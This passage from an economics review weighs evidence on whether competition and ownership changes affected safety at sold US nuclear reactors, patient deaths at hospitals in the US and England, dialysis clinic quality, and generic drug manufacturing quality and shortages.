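All four fell at the sold plants relative to the others. Hausman describes the individual estimates as "noisy" because unsafe events are rare, but they hold up under several versions of the analysis. The sold reactors also ran more, which gave them more opportunity for malfunctions. If a reactor produces 11 percent more electricity with the same number of malfunctions, its malfunctions per unit of electricity fall by about 10 percent.

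Under-reporting is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. An emergency shutdown is hard to conceal because every operator must report each reactor's status to the NRC daily. Enforcement is decided by inspectors rather than operators, and inspectors may have watched new owners more closely than old ones, which would have hidden some of the improvement.

The troubled years before the sales could distort the results in either direction. A reactor that is out of service can't have an emergency shutdown, so the long outages of 1996 to 1998 made the pre-sale record look better on that measure. Those years probably made it look worse on enforcement, because inspectors had found dozens of problems at several of these plants.

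Davis and Wolfram counted 831 automatic emergency shutdowns between 1999 and 2009, or 0.73 per reactor per year. Sale is associated with a 30 percent fall (*p* = 0.09), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 65 percent fewer shutdowns to 5 percent more. Yet a simple plot of shutdowns per hour of operation shows little difference between the trends at sold and unsold reactors. Under a Poisson model, a study would need about 480 reactor-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall. The sold reactors had accumulated only about 350 by the end of 2009.

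Lei and Tsai re-examined the evidence on initiating events in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After correcting what they considered errors in data and method, they found a much smaller and less significant effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019), so the corrections are in dispute.

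It is a concern that the result depends on those two years, because three quarters of the sales had taken place by 2002. New owners may need years to change how a plant works, and output at the sold reactors kept rising through the decade. But two unusually good years could also produce the same result by chance. The evidence makes a large deterioration in everyday safety unlikely, but it doesn't establish whether safety improved.

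In a report for an international review meeting in April 2026, the NRC described US nuclear safety as high overall, but that doesn't show whether the sold plants are safer than the rest.

### Why a shutdown matters more at market prices

Hausman's explanation for the improvement is that an unsafe reactor loses money. Davis and Wolfram describe a typical plant with two reactors and a capacity of 2,000 megawatts. At a wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour and a fuel cost of $7, it earns

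2,000 × ($60 − $7) = $106,000 an hour

after fuel. The owner has to pay its staff and its debts whether or not the plant is running. If one of the two reactors would normally run at 90 percent of capacity, losing it for a year costs about $418 million, before any repairs.

Suppose the owner could save $5 million by postponing maintenance, but doing so would raise the chance of a year-long shutdown by 2 percentage points.

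| Owner of the reactor | Loss from a year's shutdown | Expected loss from postponing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent producer, price of $60 | $418 million | $8.4 million |
| Regulated utility that recovers 80% of the loss from customers | $84 million | $1.7 million |
| Independent producer, price of $30 | $181 million | $3.6 million |

Only the independent producer that receives $60 would do the maintenance on time. The regulated utility would save more by postponing the maintenance than it expected to lose, and so would the independent producer if the price of electricity halved. A utility that could also charge customers for the maintenance would have less reason to postpone it. In this example, the profit from each hour of operation gives the owner a reason to keep the plant safe, so stronger competition among power stations could weaken that incentive by lowering the price of electricity.

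The incentive also depends on the regulator. If inspectors were less likely to notice the missed maintenance, so that postponing it raised the chance of a shutdown by only half a percentage point, the expected loss at $60 would be $2.1 million and the owner would postpone the work. Hausman therefore warns that the result might not hold under weaker safety regulation.

High earnings can also tempt an owner to keep running a reactor that should be shut down. Shutting one down to inspect a suspicious pipe costs $53,000 an hour, and the owner gains only if the inspection prevents a more expensive problem.

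### Northeast Utilities

Northeast Utilities, a large New England electricity company, shows how the incentive can fail. According to MacAvoy and Rosenthal's *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (2005), managers held down spending on the company's nuclear plants to prepare for a more competitive electricity market, and the plants deteriorated. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors at its Millstone plant in Connecticut were out of service, and the NRC would not allow them to restart until the company had dealt with its safety problems. Two stayed shut for more than two years, and the third never reopened.

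The shutdown cost far more than a prudent company would have risked for the savings, but the savings were immediate and the shutdown came years later, after problems had built up. This resembles Savage's point that an airline can rely for a while on past investment in training and aircraft. The company was still a regulated utility when it cut costs, rather than an independent producer, which suggests that the expectation of competition can do harm before competition arrives.

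That possibility complicates comparing reactors before and after sale. If utilities neglected their plants because they expected deregulation, some of the later improvement was only recovery from damage that deregulation had helped cause. Davis and Wolfram instead attribute the long outages to leaving reactors with owners who didn't bear the full cost of failure. Excluding the outages makes this disagreement matter less for output, but it doesn't explain why each plant had deteriorated.

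### Accidents too large for the owner to pay for

The studies of the sales record no large release of radiation. By the rule of three, 350 reactor-years without a core meltdown are consistent with a risk of up to about 0.9 percent per reactor per year. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, cite an NRC estimate of 0.03 percent. The sold reactors could therefore have been nearly thirty times as dangerous as that estimate without the meltdown record showing it. Specialists' estimates have differed by about as much. Dubin and Rothwell calculate that private insurers' premiums in the 1980s implied roughly a 0.9 percent annual chance of a serious release, unless insurance was extremely expensive to administer.

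Indicators of routine safety are useful only if they move in the same direction as the risk of disaster. Hausman assumes that they do, but this is hard to verify because rare, extreme accidents account for much of the total cost of nuclear accidents.

An owner loses a great deal in a moderate accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owner faced a clean-up bill of about $1 billion and arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement power. The undamaged reactor on the same site did not restart until October 1985. Dubin and Rothwell observe that the public can lose less than the owner in such an accident, which gives the owner a strong reason to prevent it. More severe accidents, such as those at Chernobyl and Fukushima, did enormous damage outside the plant. Because of limited liability, damage beyond an owner's assets gives it no further reason to take care.

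An owner has less incentive to maintain a reactor that is close to retirement. Hausman notes that an owner with no future operating profits to protect might skip repairs, like a firm in its last period of business in Klein and Leffler's model.

### What ties rival operators together

Nuclear companies have unusual reasons to care about one another's safety. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit that inspects their plants. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies, who can recognise poor practice that written rules might not cover. The institute rates each plant and gives the results to the company's management but doesn't publish them, so the pressure to improve comes from fellow executives rather than customers.

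Companies accept this partly because an accident at one plant can bring new rules or shutdowns at all of them. They also lose little by helping a rival, since another company's reactor hardly affects the price they receive. Competition may still limit what they share. During the 2000s, output kept rising at the reactors that had been sold but was roughly flat at the unsold ones, and Exelon, one of the largest fleet owners, argued that others couldn't simply copy its methods. This evidence is about operating performance, but companies may be more willing to share safety lessons.

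The Price-Anderson Act creates a financial tie. It requires each reactor owner to buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of all reactors contribute. In 1987, as Dubin and Rothwell explain, the private layer was $160 million and each reactor's contribution was at most $5 million. With 100 reactors, the total was

$160 million + 100 × $5 million = $660 million

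Neither the owner nor its suppliers had to pay for damage to the public beyond that amount. The limits have since risen greatly, and the maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

Sharing accident costs gives every company a reason to want its rivals inspected, but it weakens the link between a company's own care and what it pays. Under the 1987 terms, owners would have contributed $5 million for each reactor they owned to the $500 million shared layer after an accident at any reactor. A company with one reactor would have contributed $5 million after its own accident, while a company with 17 would have contributed $85 million. Consolidation therefore makes a company bear more of the shared cost of its own accidents, but not more of any damage above the limit.

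Dubin and Rothwell modelled a safety system that would cut a reactor's annual accident risk from 0.03 to 0.027 percent. Because the system becomes cheaper as other utilities adopt it, each owner has a reason to wait. With a maximum contribution of $5 million, an average owner waits 3.81 years. Raising the maximum to $65 million shortens the wait only to 3.58 years, but adding a 30 percent discount on the contribution for owners that install the system shortens it to 1.65 years.

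The reason is that the discount pays off after an accident at any reactor. With equal contributions of $65 million, the system saves its owner an expected $1,950 a year in payments, by making an accident at its own plant slightly less likely. With 100 reactors, there is about a 3 percent chance each year of an accident somewhere, so the discount is worth

3% × 30% × $65 million = $585,000 a year

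or 300 times as much. These figures assume that owners can't pass the contributions on to their customers and that the regulator can judge which reactors deserve the discount. On those assumptions, an owner's incentive to install the system early depends much more on whether its payments reflect its own precautions than on how large the payments are.

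## Hospital competition, mergers and patient deaths

Reactor meltdowns are too rare to compare across owners, but hospital deaths are common enough to count. In the data that Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) used in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, English hospitals treated 433,325 heart-attack patients between 2002 and 2008, and 13.8 percent of them died within 30 days. At that rate, a comparison of two groups needs only about 2,200 patients in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in deaths. (Patients at the same hospital share its staff and equipment, so a real study needs more.)

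Researchers can also compare hundreds of local hospital markets. Both the US and England have had fixed prices for some hospital care and negotiated prices for other care, so researchers can see whether competition works differently when hospitals can compete on price. However, the people at risk are the hospitals' own customers, so these studies offer no direct evidence on harm to third parties.

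### Fixed prices in the United States

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, sets the prices it pays hospitals, so a hospital can't win Medicare patients by charging less. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) studied how competition affected elderly Medicare patients outside rural areas who had heart attacks between 1985 and 1994.

To keep hospitals' quality from affecting the HHI, Kessler and McClellan calculated it from predicted market shares instead of actual ones. They estimated how distance and a hospital's size, ownership and teaching status affected patients' choices, then used those estimates to predict how many patients each hospital would receive. If two hospitals in an area have predicted shares of 80 and 20 percent, the HHI is 80² + 20² = 6,800, even if the second hospital is so good that half the patients go there.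 Kessler and McClellan also gave each zip-code area its own constant.

Before 1991 the results were ambiguous. Treatment cost less in the least competitive areas and a higher share of patients died there, but most of the differences in deaths were not statistically significant. From 1991, patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients in the most competitive quarter, a difference equal to 4.4 percent of average mortality. Their treatment also cost 8 percent more. The average HHI was about 6,350 in the least competitive quarter and 1,770 in the most competitive, equivalent to 1.6 and 5.6 hospitals of equal size.

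Part of the change seems to come from the growth of health maintenance organisations (HMOs), private insurers that negotiate prices and usually pay only for care at hospitals in their network. In states where many people belonged to HMOs, Kessler and McClellan found that competition reduced both spending and deaths. Elsewhere it raised spending, and the fall in deaths was not significant. Hospitals may have improved to satisfy private insurers, and Medicare patients may have benefited because the same staff treated them. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of competition at fixed prices. Medicare's prices weren't completely fixed either, since hospitals received more if they chose intensive treatments such as bypass surgery.

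Gowrisankaran and Town (2003), in *Competition, Payers, and Hospital Quality*, reached a different conclusion by treating Medicare and HMO patients as separate markets. They used data from Los Angeles County between 1989 and 1993, and gave each hospital an index for each type of insurance:

index = sum over patients of (patient's predicted chance of choosing the hospital × HHI of that patient's options)

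A 10 percent higher index for Medicare patients, meaning less competition for them or more of them nearby, was associated with 3.5 percent fewer heart-attack deaths and 3.4 percent fewer pneumonia deaths. The same increase for HMO patients was associated with 3.4 percent more heart-attack deaths, while the estimate for pneumonia was smaller and not statistically significant. When Gowrisankaran and Town simulated a general fall in competition, the Medicare and HMO effects offset each other and heart-attack deaths hardly changed.

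Their explanation is that Medicare paid hospitals too little. A hospital that loses money on each extra Medicare patient has a reason to let quality fall so that some of these patients go elsewhere, which they can do only if there are other hospitals nearby. HMOs, by contrast, could reward a good hospital by including it in their network.

The explanation is plausible, but the index makes it hard to confirm. A hospital with twice as many Medicare patients nearby has twice the index even if it faces the same competition. Its lower death rate might come from experience with elderly patients rather than from weak competition. Also, the indices for the other kinds of insurance explain, on average, 90 percent of the variation in any one index, so the opposite effects for Medicare and HMO patients are estimated from the remaining 10 percent.

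### The English reform of 2006

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients in England free of charge. Until the mid-2000s, most patients who needed a planned operation went to a hospital that had a contract with their local health authority. From January 2006 they could choose their hospital with advice from their general practitioner (GP), and hospitals received a fixed national price for each patient they attracted. The government also set up a website showing hospitals' waiting times, infection rates and death rates adjusted for how ill patients were.

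The reform applied everywhere at once, so no region could serve as an untouched comparison group. Cooper and colleagues assumed that it would matter more where patients had several hospitals within reach. They measured competition by the natural logarithm of *N*, the number of equal-sized hospitals that would give the same HHI, and tested whether heart-attack deaths began to fall faster after mid-2006 in areas with a higher *N*. They did. Each extra unit of ln *N* added 0.14 percentage points per quarter to the fall in the death rate. For an area with four equal hospitals rather than two, this means an extra fall of

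0.14 × 4 × (ln 4 − ln 2) = 0.39 percentage points a year

The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. If the central estimate held until the end of 2008, the death rate in the area with four hospitals would have fallen by about one percentage point relative to the other area. The average death rate was 13.8 percent.

The size of the effect depends on the model. A conventional difference-in-differences comparison of average death rates before and after the reform gives an improvement of 0.26 points for the same change in *N*, about half of what the faster trend implies. Separate estimates for each year put most of the improvement in 2007.

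*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used the same reform to compare about 160 hospitals and concluded that competition saved lives without raising costs. It examined deaths from all causes as well as from heart attacks, so the result is less likely to reflect an improvement only in heart care. But both studies depend on one national policy change in the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than similar results from two separate reforms would be.

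### The dispute over heart attacks

The most obvious objection is that people having a heart attack don't choose their hospital, and after 2006 hospitals competed for planned operations. In 2011, Bevan and Skellern, among others, questioned whether heart-attack deaths could indicate the quality of other care. That year, according to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the *BMJ* published an article by Nicholas Mays challenging the claim that competition improved care and another by Simon Stevens, then at the American company UnitedHealth, defending it.

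Cooper and colleagues chose to study heart attacks partly because patients having one can't choose their hospital. This makes it less likely that the best hospitals look dangerous because they attract the sickest patients. They also expected that competing for planned operations would lead hospitals to improve their overall management, which would improve emergency care too.

In a critical review, the British health economics institute OHE (2014) points out that studies in this field usually treat the hospital as a "black box" and don't examine how it responds to competition. Bloom and colleagues examined this response by measuring how well hospitals were managed. In an early version of their 2015 paper, as described by Cooper and colleagues, hospitals with management scores one standard deviation higher had heart-attack death rates 0.66 percentage points lower, and hospitals with more competition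 tended to be better managed.

Bloom and colleagues tested whether competition caused the better management by using the political marginality of an area as an instrument for its number of hospitals. Closing a hospital is unpopular, so governments avoid it in places where they might lose the next election, and those places end up with more hospitals. The instrument is invalid if governments also send these places extra money or better managers.

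Cities have more hospitals, so the measure of competition may also have been a proxy for urban density. Cooper and colleagues replaced it with an indicator for urban areas and, in another test, with a measure of how pupils were spread among local secondary schools. They conclude from such tests that hospital markets, not urban density, explain the result.

Their evidence on earlier trends is more mixed. With their preferred measure of competition, death rates in more and less competitive areas moved in parallel before the reform. With three of the seven alternative measures, death rates had been falling significantly more slowly in the more competitive areas, so some of those areas' later improvement could have been catching up. Hospitals with many rivals also began the decade with higher death rates from heart attacks and hip fractures, and that gap had started to narrow before patients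 could choose their hospital.

### Planned operations

If competition improves care because hospitals must attract patients, the improvement should be clearest in operations for which patients can choose a hospital. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani studied three such operations in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (2020) and found no improvement in any of them.

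| Operation | Risk before the reform | Effect of the reform at a hospital with an average number of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | 5.72% readmitted as an emergency within 28 days | +0.57 percentage points |
| Knee replacement | 1.9% readmitted as an emergency within 28 days | +0.30 percentage points |
| Heart bypass | Readmission and death both measured | No effect found |

Compared with having no rivals, having rivals raised a hospital's readmissions by about 10 percent for hip patients and 16 percent for knee patients. Hospitals with more rivals also made these patients wait longer and sent them home sooner.

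Moscelli and colleagues think the price hospitals were paid explains this. The national tariff was based on average costs in earlier years, and by their rough calculations hospitals lost more on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses. A hospital that loses money on each knee replacement has little reason to attract more patients who need one. Gowrisankaran and Town made the same argument about Medicare. The two studies cover different countries and operations, so together they make the argument more convincing than either would alone.

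The same data also support part of Cooper and colleagues' finding. After the reform, deaths among emergency heart-attack and hip-fracture patients fell more at hospitals with more rivals. Moscelli and colleagues suggest that doctors shifted effort from planned to emergency patients within the same speciality. If so, the fall in heart-attack deaths was real but a misleading measure of quality in the rest of the hospital. In any case, the quality of emergency care was only weakly correlated with the quality of planned care.

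Other results also vary by condition. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) studied about 590,000 patients and found that the reform's effects differed between heart attacks, hip fractures and strokes. They also cite a 2016 US study by Colla and others, which found that competition improved heart-attack care for Medicare patients, made no difference to readmissions after hip and knee replacements, and worsened dementia care.

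Gaynor, Propper and Seiler found in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* that the English reform saved lives in bypass surgery, which seems to contradict the table. The studies may be measuring different things. Moscelli and colleagues compared changes in quality at hospitals with more and fewer rivals, while Gaynor, Propper and Seiler compared patients' decisions before and after the reform. Patients can benefit from choice even if no hospital improves. Suppose one hospital loses 3 percent of its bypass patients and another loses 1 percent. If 100 patients a year move from the first to the second, two fewer will die each year on average.

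### Hospitals that bargained over price

The NHS had tried competition earlier, in the "internal market" of the 1990s, when hospitals competed on both price and quality for contracts to treat large numbers of patients. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) compared hospitals with different numbers of rivals within half an hour's travel, and found that competition was associated with higher death rates from heart attacks. Cooper and colleagues suggest this may be because hospitals moved resources into things that buyers could easily observe, such as shorter waiting times.

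Economists often compare this result with those for 2006 to argue that competition harms patients when hospitals can compete on price and helps them when prices are fixed. The contrast is suggestive, but the two periods differed in many other ways. In the 1990s health authorities bought care in bulk, whereas after 2006 patients chose for themselves and had far more information. By most accounts the internal market of the 1990s also gave hospitals only weak financial incentives, so it may have been a poor test of price competition. In Los Angeles, more competition for HMO patients was associated with fewer heart-attack deaths, even though HMOs negotiated their prices.

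So insurers that bargain over prices can still reward quality. An HMO has to attract members, who may care about which hospitals it offers, and it can send many patients to a hospital it trusts. But it can reward quality only if it can tell good hospitals from bad ones.

### Mergers

Mergers offer a more direct test of concentration, because some of them remove a competitor. NIHCM's *Hospital Mergers and the Unrealized Promise of Better Quality* summarises the largest study of this kind, in which Beaulieu and colleagues compared 246 US hospitals acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that didn't change hands. The table shows the difference between the two groups' changes by the third year after acquisition.

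| Measure | Change at acquired hospitals relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' experience | −0.17 standard deviations | −0.26 to −0.07 |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | −0.03 percentage points | −0.20 to 0.14 |
| Readmissions within 30 days of discharge | −0.10 percentage points | −0.53 to 0.34 |
| Correct clinical procedures | +0.22 standard deviations | 0.05 to 0.38 |

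Patients' ratings of acquired hospitals fell by the equivalent of a drop from the 50th to the 41st percentile, and the decline grew over time. Clinical procedures, such as giving antibiotics promptly, improved, but the acquisitions probably did not cause this, since nearly all of the improvement happened before them.

The result for deaths rules out a large average effect, but not a smaller one that would still matter. The average acquired hospital admitted about 3,000 Medicare patients a year, so the confidence interval runs from about six fewer deaths per hospital each year to four more. Across all 246 hospitals, the range is roughly 1,500 fewer deaths a year to 1,000 more.

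The study is also an imperfect test of concentration, because about 39 percent of the acquisitions had a buyer from another state, which would usually leave the number of local competitors unchanged. Ratings fell mainly at hospitals whose new owner already had poor ratings, and owners with good ratings brought no matching improvement. Acquisitions may therefore have spread poor care without spreading good care, as Harvard Medical School notes. Weaker competition could also have contributed. Patients can judge their own experience better than a hospital's death rate, so a hospital with fewer rivals might let patient experience worsen first. But the researchers found no decline at competing hospitals nearby, which might have occurred if acquisitions had made the whole local market less competitive.

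In England, governments rather than investors arranged the mergers, and about half of general hospitals took part in one between 1997 and 2006. Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper (2012) found little sign that these mergers improved finances, productivity, waiting times or clinical quality, although the merged hospitals treated fewer patients. Party politics influenced which hospitals merged, so the results are less likely to reflect whether those hospitals were already failing or improving.

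Recent research also measures harm outside the hospital. Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so higher hospital prices make it more expensive to employ people. Equitable Growth's *Hospital consolidation and rising health care prices lead to job losses* (2024) estimates that a merger that raised prices by 5 percent would lead to the loss of 203 jobs and $32 million in wages, concentrated among low- and middle-income workers. Data on patient deaths would not include this external harm. Setzler's *Labor and Product Market Power, Endogenous Quality, and the Consolidation of the US Hospital Industry* (2025) notes that regulators have traditionally judged mergers by their effect on consumers, and also analyzes hospitals' power over wages and their choice of quality.

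### Dialysis clinics

Dialysis clinics, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, make it easier to separate the effects of a change of owner from those of a change in competition. Medicare pays for most of their patients at set prices, and large chains have bought clinics in many towns.

Eliason and others (2020) studied more than 1,200 purchases of independent US dialysis clinics by chains. The clinics adopted their new owners' methods, giving patients more of the drugs for which Medicare paid well, replacing nurses with less qualified technicians, and putting fewer patients on the waiting list for a kidney transplant. More patients then went into hospital and more died. Market power could not explain the decline in quality, so the harm came from how the chains ran the clinics and would presumably have occurred even where competition didn't change.

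Other studies of dialysis do find harm from concentration. Moscelli and colleagues report that Wilson (2016) found lower quality at clinics in Atlanta when more of the nearby clinics had the same owner. Wollmann (2020) studied acquisitions too small to require advance notice to US antitrust authorities. Such a deal can still end local competition, for example when one of a town's only two clinics buys the other. Wollmann estimates that scrutinising these deals would save thousands of lives, at a cost far below the benefit. That estimate comes from a model of how clinics compete on quality, so it depends on how well the model predicts what clinics would do if authorities blocked more deals.

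These findings are compatible because a chain can spread harmful practices to any clinic it buys, and patients have less chance of avoiding those practices where the chain also owns the alternatives.

### The case for larger hospitals

Supporters of consolidation often argue that surgeons and nurses get better results when they treat more patients of the same kind. Suppose two hospitals each perform 100 bypasses a year, and 3 percent of the patients die. If the hospitals moved all the operations to one site, and the added practice reduced the death rate to 2.5 percent, five patients would die each year instead of six.

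However, hospitals with many patients may have better results because good hospitals attract patients, rather than because their staff get more practice. A merger also does not give surgeons more experience unless the new owner brings the patients together. If each hospital keeps its own surgical unit, the merger removes a competitor, but each surgeon performs as many operations as before. That may be one reason Beaulieu and colleagues found no clear reduction in deaths.

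Concentrating patients in fewer hospitals is a disadvantage in emergencies. A delay of several minutes can harm a heart-attack patient, and the median distance from the patients in Kessler and McClellan's study to their nearest hospital rose from 1.74 miles in 1985 to 2.47 miles in 1994. An extra hour's drive matters much less for a planned bypass.

Kessler and McClellan's results give the argument some support. After 1990, an increase of one standard deviation in hospital beds per heart-attack patient was associated with a death rate about 0.4 percentage points higher, perhaps because each member of staff saw fewer cases. This effect was separate from that of competition. Patients did best where several hospitals competed and had few spare beds. A health service can aim for this by setting a minimum number of operations for each surgical unit, which concentrates the work at fewer sites without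 putting them under one owner.

### When competition helped

The type of price does not by itself predict whether competition helped patients.

| Setting | Price | Where competition was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| US Medicare, heart attacks, 1991–94 | Largely fixed | Fewer deaths |
| Los Angeles, Medicare, 1989–93 | Largely fixed, probably with thin margins | More deaths |
| Los Angeles, HMOs, 1989–93 | Negotiated | Fewer heart-attack deaths |
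| England, 1990s | Negotiated | More heart-attack deaths |
| England after 2006, heart attacks | Fixed for planned care | Fewer deaths |
| England after 2006, hips and knees | Fixed, with larger losses | More readmissions |

When prices are fixed, hospitals cannot compete by cutting costs to charge less, but they gain from attracting patients with better care only if the price exceeds the cost of treating an extra patient. A price below that cost would explain why competition seems to have harmed hip and knee patients in England and Medicare patients in Los Angeles. Elsewhere, researchers mostly lack the data to say whether the price exceeded that cost.

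Hospitals also need to expect that somebody will notice better care. GPs can help because they send patients to the same hospitals year after year, which gives those hospitals repeat business that a patient who needs only one hip replacement does not. But a typical English practice has about six hip-replacement patients a year. At a readmission rate of 5.72 percent, it would see one readmission roughly every three years, which is too few to tell a good hospital from a poor one. Published figures can combine thousands of cases. Moscelli and colleagues report from earlier research that patients did respond to differences in quality, and that they responded more strongly after 2006.

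Even good information about hospital quality is of little use to a patient who can reach only one hospital. England introduced patient choice and published data on hospital quality within about two years of each other, soon after it had fixed prices nationally. Its experience is therefore evidence for the three changes together, and we can't tell from it how much of the fall in heart-attack deaths any one of them would have produced alone.

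## Drug makers: manufacturing quality, shortages and the speed of approval

English patients could look up a hospital's death rate before choosing it, but hospitals know much less about the drugs they buy. They can compare the prices of two generics (copies of a medicine whose patent has expired), but usually can't find out which factory made either one or how well-run that factory is. Competition may affect how carefully drug makers run their factories, and the number of makers affects whether another can take over when a factory stops production.

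### What buyers can see

Until 1984, every new medicine in the US needed extensive clinical trials, including copies of existing drugs. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) describes how Congress then created a quicker route for generics, whose makers only have to show that a copy is equivalent to the original. The law increased competition and lowered prices, as Congress intended. A generic maker can't change the drug, so it competes largely by producing it more cheaply.

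The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale in the US and inspects the factories that make them. But according to FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), an inspection shows whether a factory meets the minimum standard, not how far it exceeds it. Companies also guard information about their supply chains, so buyers can rarely trace a drug to a particular site. Buyers tend to choose among approved generics on price alone.

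Suppose a maker could spend 5 cents more per vial on maintenance and so cut the chance of a long stoppage next year from 10 percent to 2 percent. If a stoppage costs the hospital $2 per vial in substitute drugs and staff time, the maintenance saves it an average of

(10% − 2%) × $2 = 16 cents per vial

The hospital has no reason to pay either maker the extra 5 cents, even though the maintenance is worth that much to it, because a maker that skipped the maintenance could claim to have done it and charge the same. Reputation protects customers least when makers have thin margins and are unlikely to be caught cutting corners, as is often the case with generic makers.

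Contracts do little to solve the problem. Hospitals often buy through group purchasing organisations, and some contracts let the organisation leave as soon as another maker offers a lower price. Others require a maker that fails to deliver to pay the difference between the agreed price and the price of a replacement. The FDA considers these clauses weak, partly because they don't work if no other maker has enough of the drug. A maker without rivals may therefore face the smallest penalty for letting its factory deteriorate.

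Woodcock and Wosinska, who both worked at FDA, argue in *How to prevent drug shortages yet sustain quality* that a wave of US drug shortages arose because makers had let quality slip, since buyers couldn't see it and so didn't reward it. They report that 251 drugs went into shortage in 2011 and that 73 percent of them were sterile injectables. Typically a maker had stopped production to deal with contamination by microbes or particles. According to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*, they don't extend the argument to pills and liquids, because firms can increase production of those much more easily.

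The FDA later examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems had disrupted the supply of 62 percent of them. For 86 of the drugs, revenue had been falling by 12.9 percent a year before the shortage, compared with 3.3 percent for similar drugs that stayed in supply. Their prices had been falling by 2.5 percent a year, while prices of the similar drugs rose by 2.9 percent. The other 77 drugs showed no such pattern, so falling prices can explain only part of the shortages. The pattern would also appear if makers neglected unprofitable products, whether or not buyers could judge their quality.

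### Recalls and competition

Ball and colleagues tested more directly whether competition lowers manufacturing quality. They measured product competition using the Orange Book, the FDA's list of approved drugs, and related it to recalls over 12 years. The sample contained 939 recalls at 64 firms, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where one of the researchers works.

Firms recalled more drugs for manufacturing faults where competition was stronger. The increase came from recalls of dangerous products, which give managers little choice. Recalls for minor faults, where managers have more discretion, were less common. Shah told Drug Discovery and Development that firms may save money by hiring less experienced workers, servicing machines less often or buying cheaper ingredients.

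In the interview *Pressure To Produce Cheaper Generics Linked to More Hazardous Drug Recalls*, the researchers suggest that firms under competitive pressure avoid announcing recalls for minor defects when they can. Suppose the makers in a less competitive market have 10 products with serious defects and 40 with minor ones, and recall them all. In a more competitive market, makers have 12 products with serious defects and 48 with minor ones, but they recall only half of those with minor defects.

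| Market | Serious defects | Minor defects | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less competitive | 10 | 40 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| More competitive | 12 | 48 | 12 + 24 = 36 |

The more competitive market has 28 percent fewer total recalls but 20 percent more defects. Separating recalls by how much choice managers had in making them is therefore better than counting them all together. It doesn't prove that firms hid minor faults, since competition could also have reduced such faults.

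Like many comparisons between markets, the study is weakened by the fact that the markets differ in more than the number of makers. Drugs with many makers are probably older on average, and their production lines may be older too. The Orange Book is also an imperfect guide to competition because it lists approvals rather than sales. FDA found that companies were selling only 39 percent of the generics for which they had active approvals in June 2019, so a drug with many approved makers may have few companies selling it.

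### Where the factory is

Recalls don't show whether a product hurt anyone. Noh and others (2025) looked for harm to patients by matching 2,443 generic drugs from the US and emerging economies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Not all generic drugs have the same quality, study finds*. Drugs made in India had a 54 percent higher rate of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability or death, than equivalent drugs made in the US. Becker's Hospital Review's *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events* reports that this figure accounts for the volume of drugs sold.

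The comparison in Seoul National University's *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal* required a new source of data on where companies made each drug. Hospitals and patients don't normally have this data, so the result is evidence that generics that look the same to a buyer may differ in safety.

The study compares places of manufacture, so it isn't evidence about competition. An Indian and an American factory can make the same drug for the same market and face the same rivals. John Gray, one of the researchers, does think competition contributes to problems with older generics. In the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India have*, he said that prices for these drugs keep falling and that the pressure to hold down costs may compromise quality. His explanation is plausible, but a comparison of countries can't establish it.

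The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, an industry group, rejected the study. It objects that the FDA's database links drugs to adverse events without showing that the drugs caused them, according to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study linking Indian generics to higher*. This is true of any single report, but it is a weaker objection to a comparison of equivalent drugs, unless patients who take the Indian versions are sicker to begin with or their doctors report a larger share of adverse events.

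### When one plant makes most of the supply

A natural disaster can shut down even a well-run factory. In late September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a plant in Marion, North Carolina, owned by Baxter, a medical supplies company. The plant was making 60 percent of the country's intravenous fluids and peritoneal dialysis solutions, or 1.5 million bags a day, according to Reuters, and hospitals had to cut back on elective procedures. Mundell (2024) reported in *U.S. Scrambles to Find Hospital IV Fluids After Helene Damages NC Plant* that within two weeks a second hurricane was heading for a B. Braun plant in Florida that made roughly another 25 percent of the nation's intravenous fluids.

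Those two shares alone give an HHI of 60² + 25² = 4,225, more than twice the level at which US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated. How hard it would be to replace a lost plant also depends on spare capacity, which the HHI doesn't measure. FDA says drug factories typically run at more than 80 percent of capacity. If the remaining makers of intravenous fluids had been running at exactly 80 percent, they could have raised their output from 40 to 50 percent of the normal supply, replacing only a sixth of what Baxter had been making.

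With five equal plants at 80 percent of capacity, the other four could have replaced a lost plant completely, by going from 80 to 100 percent of the normal supply. In general, if *n* equal plants each use a fraction *u* of their capacity, the rest can cover the loss of one only if

n ≥ 1/(1 − u)

If a drug is made in equal-sized plants running at 90 percent of capacity, it takes ten plants for the others to be able to replace the output of one that shuts down. An industry that saves money by running its factories nearly full therefore needs more of them to be equally secure against a shutdown.

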